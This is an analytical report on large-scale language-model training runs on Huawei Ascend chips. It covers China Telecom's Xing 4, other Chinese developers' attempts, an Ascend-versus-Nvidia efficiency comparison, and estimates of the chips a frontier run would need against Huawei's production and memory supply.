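A small delay becomes more likely to affect the whole cluster as the number of servers grows. Suppose each server has a 0.1% chance of a delay in any step. With 64 servers, about 6% of steps have a delay on at least one server. With 1,024 servers, 64% do.

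The team reserved most CPU cores for training and moved background programs, monitoring and hardware interrupts to the remaining cores. It also divided the training cores among tasks so that data loading, for example, could not interrupt the process that launches operations. Together, these changes raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 accelerators and by 5–10% on 8,192.

These measurements come from the actual pre-training workload and are the only throughput results in the report from the full 8,192-card cluster. The team published only the percentage gains, not the tokens per second before or after the change, so outsiders can't calculate MFU.

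The TeleChat3 team had measured a larger gain, 10–15%, on clusters of up to 4,096 devices. The benefit therefore depends on the initial amount of interference as well as cluster size.

### How many chips are in 8,192 cards?

*TeleChat to Xing4* uses "cards", "accelerators" and "NPUs" without defining them. Each 910C contains two dies, so the main run may have used either 8,192 or 16,384 dies.

In the 1,024-NPU test, the team split each layer among four NPUs, each sequence among 32, and the data eight ways. Since 4 × 32 × 8 = 1,024, each NPU in this test is one device in software. *HyperParallel-FSDP* describes the same sharding method and uses a peak speed that fits a single die. If the team also counted each die as an NPU, its 1,024 NPUs were 512 complete 910Cs. This matches the 512 accelerators on which it first tested the CPU changes, and it suggests that "accelerator" and "card" mean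 the whole package. The full run would then have used 16,384 dies.

Huawei's own announcement, however, describes the same run as using "8192张NPU" (8,192 NPUs), according to 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026). If an NPU is again one die, the run used only 4,096 packages.

Zhidx reports that a current China Telecom run uses more than 10,000 chips in hundreds of servers, which is another clue that "chips" may mean dies. A server of this generation holds eight two-die 910Cs, so 10,000 packages would need 1,250 servers, but 10,000 dies would need only 625. However, journalists may have used the numbers loosely, and this is a different run.

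The Xing 4 cluster was therefore rated at either about 3.1 × 10¹⁸ or 6.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so any MFU calculated from the number of cards could be off by a factor of two.

### How much training the model received

China Telecom hasn't published the token count, so the total computation depends on an assumed count. The table uses Pangu Pro MoE's 13 trillion tokens as a low value and DeepSeek V4-Pro's 33 trillion as a high one. The durations assume no interruptions and 60 useful TFLOP/s per die, which is close to the estimate for TeleChat3.

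| Assumed tokens | Training computation | Days on 8,192 dies | Days on 16,384 dies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 31 | 16 |
| 20 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 48 | 24 |
| 33 trillion | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 79 | 40 |

Even the highest of these totals is less than a third of what Huawei reports for the dense Pangu Ultra. The run could have taken from a few weeks to several months, because the actual speed and the time lost to failures are also unknown.

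China Telecom said more about reliability in a series of livestreams that began in late November, but press accounts disagree on the numbers. Zhidx reports that cluster availability rose from 81.8% to 99.1%. 量子位 (QbitAI)'s *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) puts availability above 96%. A cluster loses 4.4 hours a day at 81.8% availability, about an hour at 96%, and 13 minutes at 99.1%.

The two articles may refer to different periods, clusters or definitions. "Availability" might also mean the share of time the machines are ready for use, which would not account for work repeated after a failure. Neither number therefore reliably measures goodput.

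Engineers inspected the computing, network and storage equipment before the cluster went into service and found more than 150 potential faults, according to Zhidx. 量子位 reports that recovery from a failure used to take three hours and now takes minutes. At three hours per recovery, one failure a day would have taken up 12.5% of the cluster's time, so faster recovery was probably a large part of the improvement.

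China Telecom also claimed on the livestream that its training efficiency had risen from 60% to 93% of that of equivalent Nvidia hardware. "Equivalent" seems to mean Nvidia chips with the same total rated speed, but 量子位 doesn't name the Nvidia chip, the model or the test. The 93% is a ratio to Nvidia's efficiency, not an MFU. It would correspond to an MFU of about 37% if Nvidia's were 40%, but under 19% if Nvidia's were 20%.

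### The released model and its test scores

China Telecom released a smaller Xing 4 model with 29 billion parameters in September 2026. It published the weights of the 285-billion-parameter model as Xing4.1-Preview in November and formally launched it on 4 December, as IT之家's *中国电信发布星辰大模型 Xing4.1-Preview，基于国产芯片、框架完成训练* (2026) reports. Faisal's *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (2026) reports that the weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

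The best available outside test comes from SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. DoNews' *星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview正式发布 以技术创新推动国产AI普惠应用* carries China Telecom's summary of the November results, and Zhidx names some of the competitors:

| Test | Xing4.1-Preview | Rank | Scores of other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent tasks, in which a model plans and uses tools | 96.2 | Joint third | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash: 96.6; Hy3: 96.2 |
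| Programming | 73.3 | Third | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, July version: about 63 |

The top three models in the agent test are only 0.4 points apart, so the test hardly separates them. The programming result is more impressive, but the competitor ten points behind is an older version of DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, and neither article gives a score for the much larger V4-Pro. The results suggest that Xing4.1-Preview is competitive with good mid-sized open models in Chinese tests, but they don't show that it matches the best open models of any size.

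Zhidx also tried the model on five tasks, including planning an emergency delivery and writing code. It liked the results overall but found inconsistent details across long documents and some weaknesses in the code. It did not run other models on the same tasks, so its impressions are of little use for comparing this model with others.

Results on widely used international benchmarks are harder to find. Faisal wrote on 29 November that the model's official page contained no scores and advised readers not to trust third-party results before the formal launch. The technical report has none either. Anyone can now run these benchmarks, because the weights are available in formats for common PyTorch tools as well as MindSpore.

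China Telecom says it used domestic chips and a domestic framework throughout (谭, 2026, *中国电信Xing4.1-Preview*). The technical report documents this clearly for pre-training. Its post-training chapter names neither the chip nor MindSpore, and describes reinforcement learning with Slime and SGLang, two open-source tools based on PyTorch. Both can work with Ascend, so this doesn't contradict the claim about chips, but it makes it less certain that the framework was domestic throughout.

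### The trillion-parameter run

China Telecom is now training a Xing 4 model with around a trillion parameters on Ascend. It reported training the 1,119-billion-parameter TeleChat3 a year earlier, so this is at least its second model of that size.

According to 量子位, the new model had a lower loss than the 285-billion-parameter model, which normally means that it predicts text better, but it did worse in evaluations. The engineers found that the training and inference software calculated slightly different results for the same model. They had tolerated differences of around one part in a hundred at the smaller size. After they aligned the two programs layer by layer to within 8 × 10⁻⁸, the scores returned to normal.

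Some training data that caused no trouble for the smaller model also produced spikes in the larger one. These accounts come from China Telecom's livestream, and outsiders can't check them. Still, a company promoting its success has little reason to invent such problems, and the mismatch is plausible for a team that trains with one program and evaluates with another.

ITBear's *中国电信直播展现星辰大模型训练与智能体落地进程* (2026) reports that the team showed its monitoring screens, intermediate checkpoints and training data during the livestreams. The run was still in progress on 3 December, and China Telecom had not announced a completion date.

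## Other Chinese developers that tried to train on Ascend

Huawei claims that Chinese developers trained about half of the country's 70 most powerful language models on Ascend in 2023, according to The Decoder (2024). But Blablová and Rahman, in a count for Epoch AI, found that over 90% of 130 Chinese models from 2017 to 2024 used Western hardware. Huawei's figure amounts to about 35 Ascend models, which would make up about 27% of a sample that size. The two counts may cover different models, and Huawei may have included models that developers only fine-tuned on its chips.

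In *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, published in the South China Morning Post in June, Shen (2026) wrote that none of China's top models was yet known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips, although a growing number of labs were experimenting with it. Huawei would presumably count Pangu Ultra as an exception. For most other developers, the public record is a sentence in a speech or press release, often without the name of the chip.

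### Complaints about software and heat

In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that bugs in Huawei's software were slowing China's efforts to replace Nvidia. Its mostly unnamed sources described chips that crashed during training and said CANN was hard to use. Poor documentation also made errors hard to trace. Huawei responded by sending engineers to customers, including Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek, to help them move their training code from CUDA.

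*Accelerating Model Training on Ascend Chips*, a later paper by Huawei's own engineers, describes many software problems. The software has improved since then, but reports from late 2026 describe some of the same kinds of problems.

The evidence for overheating is weaker. Around mid-2025, The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had not placed large orders for the 910C, and that overheating had given Ascend chips a reputation for being unreliable. The companies had other reasons to hold back, since they had invested years of work in CUDA and Huawei competes with them in cloud computing. On the 18,000-chip cluster that Huawei's tuning engineers described, the main faults were bad links, unstable ports and failing memory, so heat was probably not the main cause of lost time there.

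### iFlytek

iFlytek, a speech-recognition company under US sanctions since 2019, committed itself to Ascend early. On 24 October 2023 it and Huawei unveiled Feixing-1, a cluster in the ten-thousand-chip class. On 30 January 2024 iFlytek released Spark 3.5, which it said it had trained on that cluster. The 14 weeks in between would be enough for a large pre-training run, and iFlytek may have started before the official launch. The claim rests on the two companies' word.

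iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, has described the hardware in two very different ways. In August 2023 Liu said that Huawei's chip could match Nvidia's A100. In 2025 Liu said that, until late 2024, the 910B had been only 20% as efficient as Nvidia chips at training reasoning models, and that joint work with Huawei had since raised this to nearly 80%.

The first statement is a fair comparison of rated speeds, because a 910B peaks at 376 TFLOP/s and an A100 at 312. The second is about how much of that speed a developer could use. If the two chips have similar peaks, a job that takes a month on Nvidia chips would take five months at 20% and about five and a half weeks at 80%. A company at 20% would fall far behind competitors with the same number of chips.

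The two percentages shouldn't be applied to pre-training, though, because much of the work in training a reasoning model is reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference. A low starting figure could therefore reflect poor inference software as much as poor training software. Liu also didn't specify which Nvidia chip was the reference.

### ByteDance

In September 2024, Reuters' *ByteDance plans new AI model trained with Huawei chips, sources say* cited three people who said that ByteDance planned to train a language model mainly on the 910B. One of them expected the model to be less powerful than Doubao, ByteDance's main model. A ByteDance spokesman said that "the entire premise here is wrong" and denied that the company was developing a new model. Huawei did not reply to Reuters.

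ByteDance had ordered more than 100,000 910Bs that year but had received fewer than 30,000 by July. The order equaled half of the 910Bs Huawei reportedly made in 2024, so supply held ByteDance back more than any reluctance to buy. Two of the people said the shortage and the 910B's limited computing power had kept the company from setting a date.

Still, 30,000 chips would make a cluster more than three times the size of the one Huawei used for Pangu Ultra. ByteDance mainly used its 910Bs for inference, so a long training run would have taken chips away from products with fast-growing demand.

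More than two years later, ByteDance confirmed that it had pre-trained a model on Chinese chips. Zhu Wenjia, who leads work on post-training at ByteDance, said in a speech that the company had pre-trained its open Seed-OSS models on "domestic cards", according to *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026), published on 5 December. Zhu added that the experience would help with larger runs on the next generation of domestic chips.

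Seed-OSS was a substantial project. According to ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (2025), the model has 36 billion parameters and the team trained it on 12 trillion tokens. If it uses all its parameters for every token, pre-training took:

6 × 36 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a quarter of Pangu Ultra's total and twice Pangu Pro MoE's. Without interruptions, a cluster of 4,000 910B2s could finish the training in about six and a half weeks at the 43% MFU that CTyun measured on a dense model.

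It is uncertain whether the chips were Ascends, because Zhu didn't name the manufacturer. Zhu also didn't give the size of the cluster or the run's MFU, though Zhu reported an MFU of more than 55% for MegaScale, a training system ByteDance built in 2023. The documentation for VeOmni, ByteDance's open training framework, includes a guide to training Seed-OSS and covers Ascend as well as chips from Cambricon, another Chinese manufacturer. Ascend is a reasonable guess given ByteDance's large purchases in 2024, and Seed-OSS, with 36 billion parameters, could be the smaller model that Reuters described. But ByteDance hasn't named the chip, so Seed-OSS is only possible evidence about Ascend.

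### Zhipu

Zhipu, a Beijing developer that the US government sanctioned in January 2025, has one model clearly linked to Ascend. The press has also linked a larger Zhipu model to Ascend, but with much less evidence.

The first is GLM-Image, an image generator from January 2026. Zhipu and Huawei said that the whole training process ran on Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers, the same type used in the Pangu Ultra cluster, with the MindSpore framework. The model combines a 9-billion-parameter language model, which plans the image, with a 7-billion-parameter decoder that draws it. Zhipu initialized the language model from its existing GLM-4-9B rather than training it from scratch. GLM-Image is evidence that an outside developer can train image models on Ascend with Huawei's help, at a scale far below that of a leading language model.

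The second is GLM-5, Zhipu's main language model, released a month later. Some news and technology sites wrote that Zhipu had trained it on Ascend too, which would be a major result. According to Zhipu's report, *GLM-5* (2026), the model has 744 billion parameters, uses 40 billion for each token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the highest estimate for China Telecom's Xing 4.

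Zhipu's report, by contrast, describes GLM-5 as "full-stack adapted to Chinese GPU ecosystems" and names seven domestic platforms, including Ascend. The work ranged from low-level kernels to inference frameworks. Nobody pre-trains one model separately on seven kinds of chips, so "adapted" must mean that the finished model can run on them.

One of Zhipu's design choices also concerns inference. DeepSeek had chosen the number of attention heads in V3 to suit Nvidia's H800, and Zhipu considered that number wrong for other hardware. It used a third fewer heads and made each one wider, which reduces the arithmetic needed to generate text but leaves the training computation unchanged.

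The press claim probably confuses adapting GLM-5 to Ascend with training it there. Zhipu had just publicised a small image model trained on Ascend, and it would very likely have publicised a 744-billion-parameter one too. Shen's statement about China's top models also came four months after GLM-5's release. Zhipu could still have used Ascend for part of the training.

### Meituan

The largest reported training run on domestic chips was by Meituan, a company best known for food delivery. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, says that Meituan finished the full training of LongCat-2.0 in June 2026 on a cluster of 50,000 domestic accelerators, nearly three times the size of the 18,000-chip Ascend cluster.

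Chi and Xu don't name the manufacturer, although they name Ascend when they discuss China Telecom and DeepSeek. Meituan may simply have kept the supplier confidential. Zhipu's list alone contains six other Chinese chipmakers: Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. Because the chip is unnamed, LongCat-2.0 (earlier LongCat-2.0-Preview) is evidence that Chinese chips can support very large training runs, but not evidence about Ascend.

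### Intern Lumina U2

Smaller projects have published details that the big companies keep private. One of the most useful reports is *Intern Lumina U2* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, with two co-authors from Huawei. The model interprets images, video and 3D objects, and generates and edits images. It has 16.9 billion parameters and uses about 1.4 billion of them for each token.

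The team trained the model on 1,024 Ascend 910Bs and ran the same recipe on a smaller number of Nvidia GPUs for reference.

| | Ascend run | Nvidia run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 1,024 | 192 |
| Sequences per step | 1,024 | 192 |
| Tokens in the first two stages | 250 billion | 250 billion |
| Tokens in the next two stages | 500 billion | 200 billion |
| Tokens in fine-tuning | 300 billion | 200 billion |
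| Total tokens | 1.05 trillion | 650 billion |

Both runs started from an existing language model, LLaDA2.0-mini, and only the parts that handle visual input and output were trained from scratch. Training the language part on Ascend took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of Pangu Ultra's total, and the part that generates images took additional compute.

The run tested endurance better than its small token total suggests. Its five stages add up to about 77,000 steps if every sequence was full, compared with just over 1,500 in the Shenzhen team's post-training of DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Ascend version became the main model and ranked first among similar models on six of ten image-understanding tests. Serious arithmetic errors would probably have prevented that. The Nvidia run used fewer tokens and smaller batches, so comparing the two runs can't show which hardware gives better results.

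Yu and colleagues also describe moving their code from GPUs to Ascend chips. A single import redirected the ordinary CUDA calls, so the team didn't have to rewrite each one, but the specialised operations needed much more attention.

| Difference from the GPU software | Effect on unmodified code | What the team did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In an attention mask, "true" means "ignore this token", the opposite of PyTorch's convention | Wrong results without an error message | Inverted the mask |
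| The attention interface for sequences of different lengths ignores custom masks | Wrong results without an error message | Used the interface for dense masks |
| The ready-made kernel for expert layers has no backward pass | The layers can run but can't learn | Wrote the gradient calculation by hand |
| The FlashAttention library doesn't exist for Ascend | The image decoder doesn't run | Rebuilt its attention with Ascend's own kernels |

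The two silent errors are the most dangerous. With an inverted mask, a token attends to the tokens it should not see, yet the program keeps running and the loss may still fall. An engineer could easily blame the data or the learning rate. China Telecom's method of comparing each operation with a trusted version would catch the mistake, but only if a team knows to look for it. An inverted mask is a concrete example of how the hard-to-trace errors in the complaints reported by the Financial Times two years earlier can arise.

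A developer who only wanted to run the finished model would never have noticed the missing backward pass.

Memory was the main constraint on the training setup. Yu and colleagues divided the parameters and optimizer state among groups of 24 or 32 chips and recomputed intermediate results. They also released unused memory every 20 steps instead of every 100, because sequences of varying length left small unusable gaps in memory. This took a little extra time but allowed longer sequences on each chip.

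Ascend had one advantage for inference. Its kernel could use a layer's 256 experts as they were stored during training, while the team's GPU code first had to split them into separate matrices and keep a second copy.

### BitCPM-CANN

ModelBest, a Beijing company that makes small language models, used Ascend to train its BitCPM-CANN models, in which each main parameter takes one of only three values. Such a parameter carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so 8 billion would fit in about 1.6 gigabytes instead of the 16 gigabytes needed in 16-bit form.

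ModelBest releases its models through the open-source group OpenBMB. According to the model card for OpenBMB's *BitCPM-CANN-3B*, the training system integrates quantization-aware training into Megatron with MindSpeed, the combination Huawei used for Pangu Ultra. In quantization-aware training, the model calculates with rounded parameters while the optimizer keeps precise copies, so the model learns to work around the rounding. The team wrote its own Ascend operators for the three-valued arithmetic.

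OpenBMB calls this the first "end-to-end" system of its kind built for Ascend. That phrase describes the software and doesn't establish that every model started from random parameters, since quantization-aware training can also begin with an existing model. The project shows that an outside team could extend Huawei's training software to an uncommon method. It doesn't test the reliability of large clusters, because the larger of the two published models has 8 billion parameters. OpenBMB has released the weights, so anyone can test the results.

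### A direct comparison with Nvidia

Claims such as iFlytek's 80% are hard to judge because the companies don't publish the tests behind them. *ForgeTrain*, a September 2026 paper by researchers from ModelBest and three Chinese universities, contains something close to a controlled comparison. It measures training speed for a model of about a billion parameters on two Ascend 910s and on two Nvidia H100s, with the same total batch size and the same formula for MFU.

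The paper's main purpose was to test whether AI agents can write training software. For each combination of model and chip, an agent wrote a program from scratch. The agent first had to reproduce the existing software's calculations exactly and could then change them to gain speed. The table gives MFU before and after.

| Model and hardware | Existing software | AI-written software | Relative gain |
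| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 H100s | 48.5% | 50.8% | 4.7% |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 Ascend 910s | 40.2% | 46.4% | 15.5% |
| 1 billion parameters, 32 Ascend 910s | 33.6% | 37.0% | 10% |
| 130 million parameters, 2 Ascend 910s | 23.0% | 30.6% | 33.2% |

Ascend's MFU for the larger model was 83% of the H100's with existing software and 91% with the AI-written programs. These ratios make iFlytek's 80% and China Telecom's 93% believable as claims about utilization, but they don't mean that Ascend chips are nearly as fast as H100s. If the Ascend devices were 910B2s, the best results in the table correspond to about 174 TFLOP/s for Ascend and 502 TFLOP/s for the H100.

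Training on two chips is also easier than training on a large cluster, because each chip holds a full copy of the model and the network only carries gradients. On 32 chips, MFU with Huawei's MindSpeed was 33.6%, about a sixth lower than on two. Some of that difference may come from other settings, but a ratio measured on two chips can't be carried over to 8,192. A large mixture-of-experts model would also have to send tokens between chips to reach different experts, which these models don't do.

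The agents found more room for improvement on Ascend. Their programs overtook the existing software after three to five rounds of revision, compared with roughly 12 to 20 on the H100. They gained 15.5% and 33.2% in the two-chip Ascend tests, but 5% to 9% for dense models on the H100. So in 2026 the standard Ascend software still ran well below the speed the chips could reach, at least for small models. The paper lists no Huawei affiliations, which makes it the most independent evidence on the subject.

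It also suggests a way around one of the oldest complaints about Ascend, that companies wanting faster kernels had to wait for Huawei's engineers, as they often did in 2024. If an AI agent can do some of that work, the smaller community around Ascend becomes less of a handicap. But an agent can't change the chip's firmware or repair a faulty link, and nobody has yet published a similar result for a cluster of thousands of Ascend chips.

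The team also checked that the faster programs trained properly. It ran the last 48,000 steps of the billion-parameter model's pre-training twice on 32 Ascend chips, once with MindSpeed and once with the agent's program, and the final losses were 1.3227 and 1.3226. But the MindSpeed model scored more than four points higher on two of eight benchmarks, though the two models' average scores were within a point. Gaps of a few points on individual tests, like many of those in the Pangu papers, can therefore arise between models with almost identical training losses.

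## How the runs compare with each other and with frontier training runs

The table lists the main attempts to train on Ascend, plus two large runs on Chinese chips whose maker nobody has named. An empty cell means nobody disclosed the figure. The FLOP totals are calculated using the rule of six, and MFU figures marked "calculated" were calculated from published throughput.

| Run | Chip | Number of chips | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Training FLOP | MFU | Phase trained | Evidence |
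| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PanGu-α | 910 | 2,048 | 207B | 320–409B | 4–5 × 10²³ | | Pre-training | Huawei paper |
| PanGu-Σ | 910 | 512 | 1,085B (about 13B) | 329B | 2.6 × 10²² | 4% calculated | Continued pre-training | Huawei paper |
| Pangu Ultra | 910B | 8,192 | 135B | 13.2T | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 52% | Pre- and post-training | Huawei paper |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 910B | About 6,000 | 718B (39B) | | | 30% reported, 15–22% calculated | Pre- and post-training | Huawei paper, weights |
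| Pangu Pro MoE | 910B | About 4,000 | 72B (16.5B) | 13T | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | | Pre-training, starting point disputed | Huawei paper, weights |
| TeleChat3 (largest) | Probably 910B | 8,192 | 1,119B | | | | Pre- and post-training | Paper with Huawei co-authors |
| Xing 4 | 910C | 8,192 | 285B (17B) | | | | Pre-training | China Telecom paper, weights |
| DeepSeek R2 | Ascend, version unknown | | | | | | Unknown, reportedly failed | Unnamed sources |
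| DeepSeek V4-Pro (Shenzhen) | 910C | At least 1,000 | 1,600B (49B) | About 36B (estimate) | About 10²² | 34.9% | Post-training | Local government, press |
| Intern Lumina U2 | 910B | 1,024 | 16.9B (1.4B) | 1.05T | 9 × 10²¹ | | Training from an existing model | Paper with Huawei co-authors |
| Seed-OSS | Unnamed Chinese chip | | 36B | 12T | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | | Pre-training | ByteDance speech, weights |
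| LongCat-2.0 | Unnamed Chinese chip | 50,000 | | | | | "Full training" | State media |

### What the documented runs have in common

All five large runs since 2025 that have a technical paper used between about 4,000 and 8,192 chips. Blablová and Rahman noted in July 2025 that Huawei's disclosed runs used only several thousand chips, compared with hundreds of thousands for frontier training. Published chip counts have not grown since, although 8,192 of the newer 910Cs have twice the rated speed of the same number of 910Bs.

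Huawei can build larger clusters than this, since its tuning engineers worked on one with 18,000 Ascend chips. Developers may have stopped at about 8,000 chips because pipeline bubbles would have offset much of the gain from adding more.

Huawei staff took part in every Ascend run in the table. They also helped DeepSeek with R2, so their presence doesn't guarantee success. No company is known to have attempted a large Ascend run without them.

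The successful teams also designed their models to suit the chip, while DeepSeek carried over methods it had developed on Nvidia hardware. This difference may explain the outcomes, but DeepSeek's tight schedule may also explain them, and one failure isn't enough evidence to tell which mattered.

### What the record leaves out

Companies have good reasons to write papers about the large runs they complete but usually none to write about those they abandon, so the public hears about an abandoned run only if somebody talks to a journalist. That happened with R2 because reporters were watching DeepSeek closely. If a less famous company had given up after two months, the story might never have appeared. The only other account of an abandoned large run is the anonymous essay about Huawei's failed 230-billion-parameter run.

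As a result, nobody can estimate a success rate. The public record would look about the same whether six of eight attempts had succeeded or six of 30, with six papers and one or two leaks. The papers can still show that a run of a given size is possible, because that requires only one accurately reported success.

The same bias affects the numbers in the papers. Huawei reported Pangu Ultra's MFU after months of tuning, so the percentages are probably close to the best the team achieved. It did not report how much of the calendar time was productive.

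The table may also omit successful Ascend runs, and so understate how much training happens on Ascend. Blablová and Rahman point out that Chinese companies that use Huawei chips risk sanctions under US rules. This could be why ByteDance and Meituan said "domestic" without naming a manufacturer.

### How large frontier runs are

Developers of the leading US models no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and listed it as the largest known run before GPT-6 appeared. The estimate is 47 times Pangu Ultra's total.

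OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls GPT-6 Astra the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, 2026). OpenAI hasn't published the run's efficiency or length, so its total compute is a guess. If each GPU did 473 useful TFLOP/s, as Reflection reports for its B300s in *Beam Model Technical Report*, 100,000 of them would do about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A run twice as efficient or twice as long would reach about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

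The newest models could have used even more compute. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4 gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. This is only an extrapolation, so the calculations below use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more likely to be too low than too high.

Chinese developers work at a much smaller scale. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro with about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Zhipu pre-trained GLM-5 with about 6.8 × 10²⁴. Huawei had already matched the scale of these leading Chinese labs in 2025, when it trained Pangu Ultra on its own chips. This comparison somewhat overstates Huawei's progress, because Pangu Ultra is a dense model, and MoE models like V4-Pro and GLM-5 run much less efficiently on the 910B.

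These runs are smaller mostly because the labs have smaller budgets. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined in the year before the estimate. The gap in model capability is smaller than the gap in compute. DeepSeek puts V4 three to six months behind the best models. The Council on Foreign Relations considers this broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month US lead, though it thinks the gap may be widening. A Chinese lab can therefore compete for users in China without a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

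### How many Ascend chips a frontier run would need

The calculation needs only the useful speed of one chip:

days = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip × 86,400)

The table uses four speeds. The first is Pangu Ultra's 52% MFU on a 910B2. The second is the throughput Huawei published for Pangu Ultra MoE, which is a safer basis than the reported 30%. The third applies the Shenzhen team's 34.9% to a whole 910C. The fourth comes from Cunningham's central estimate for the 950DT and is the only one that allows for failures.

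| Basis for the speed | Useful TFLOP/s per chip | 10²⁵ FLOP on 8,192 chips | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 8,192 chips | Chips for 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days | Chips for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 910B, dense model | 196 | 72 days | 10 years | 5,900 | 296,000 |
| 910B, MoE model | 56 | 252 days | 35 years | 20,700 | 1,030,000 |
| 910C, MoE post-training | 262 | 54 days | 7 years | 4,400 | 221,000 |
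| 950DT, Cunningham's estimate | 113 | 125 days | 17 years | 10,200 | 510,000 |

Clusters that Huawei and China Telecom have already used could handle a training run the size of V4-Pro's. Grok 4's would need at least 25 times as many chips as any documented Ascend run has used, and probably more.

The last column is also optimistic, because it assumes that a much larger cluster would be as efficient as a small one. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, a cluster of 296,000 chips would be interrupted about every ten minutes. If the whole job had to restart each time, it would make almost no progress. Developers at this scale need software that keeps the rest of the cluster running while one group of chips recovers, and nobody has published a test of such software on an Ascend cluster near this size.

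Batch size is another difficulty. If Huawei expanded the cluster to 296,000 chips by adding copies of Pangu Ultra, it would need a batch 36 times as large, or about 300 million tokens, to keep idle time unchanged. Enlarging the batch that much would bring diminishing returns for learning. A larger model would spread over more chips, so the cluster would hold fewer copies, but engineers would have to manage more traffic between chips.

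### How many chips Huawei can make

Estimates of Ascend production differ partly because analysts count different things. The table includes SemiAnalysis's estimates, as reported by The Decoder, and figures from a Bloomberg report on Huawei's plans, as cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

| Year | Lower figure | Higher figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 200,000 910Bs (Blablová and Rahman) | 507,000 Ascend chips (The Decoder) |
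| 2025 | 400,000 910Bs and 910Cs, a target (Blablová and Rahman) | About 800,000 (Epoch AI and The Decoder) |
| 2026 | Up to 1.6 million dies, a plan (IEEE ComSoc) | 1.5 million packaged chips (Epoch AI) |

The two figures for 2026 differ by nearly a factor of two once dies are converted to chips. The 910C and the 950 each have two computing dies, so 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 chips. The higher figure is probably the better estimate, because Bloomberg's sources described the plan in 2025, before the 950PR entered mass production.

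Epoch AI breaks its estimate down into 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. On paper, these would equal about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia in the same year. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within the estimate's margins of error.

Even this small output would be enough for one frontier run, since a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run at 35% MFU for 100 days would use about 19% of it. But Huawei divides its output among dozens of companies, and a developer needs many more chips for experiments and serving users than for its largest run. The same run on 950DTs alone would need more of them than Huawei is likely to make this year.

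Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 study by Ben Cottier, who estimates that Huawei's Ascend site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger would have about 105,000. At 35% MFU, the whole Horinger site could complete a run like Grok 4's in a little over five months and one like V4-Pro's in three days.

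That assumes Huawei could connect the whole site as one cluster and spare it from other work, neither of which is known. Runs of this size have become routine for US developers. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, needed roughly twice as much computation as Pangu Ultra. Lee (2025) estimated that the largest data center in 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs in a month, and expected Colossus 2 to more than double that number by the end of 2026.

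### Memory is the tightest limit

Analysts disagree about how easily Huawei can get the computing dies. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of that year. It estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, of which Ascend would need at most 20,000. Tom's Hardware is less optimistic, because SMIC gets far fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC does. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three for similar TSMC processes.

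Sources agree more about high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei depends on smuggling and on Chinese manufacturers, mainly CXMT. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM is enough for only about 240,000 of this year's 950DTs.

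Huawei's behaviour supports this. At its September conference, it admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It also brought the training version of its next chip, the 960, forward by three quarters. In early December, it asked prospective buyers of the 960DT to supply their own HBM (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*). US rules keep those customers from buying HBM, so Huawei probably would not have asked if it had enough.

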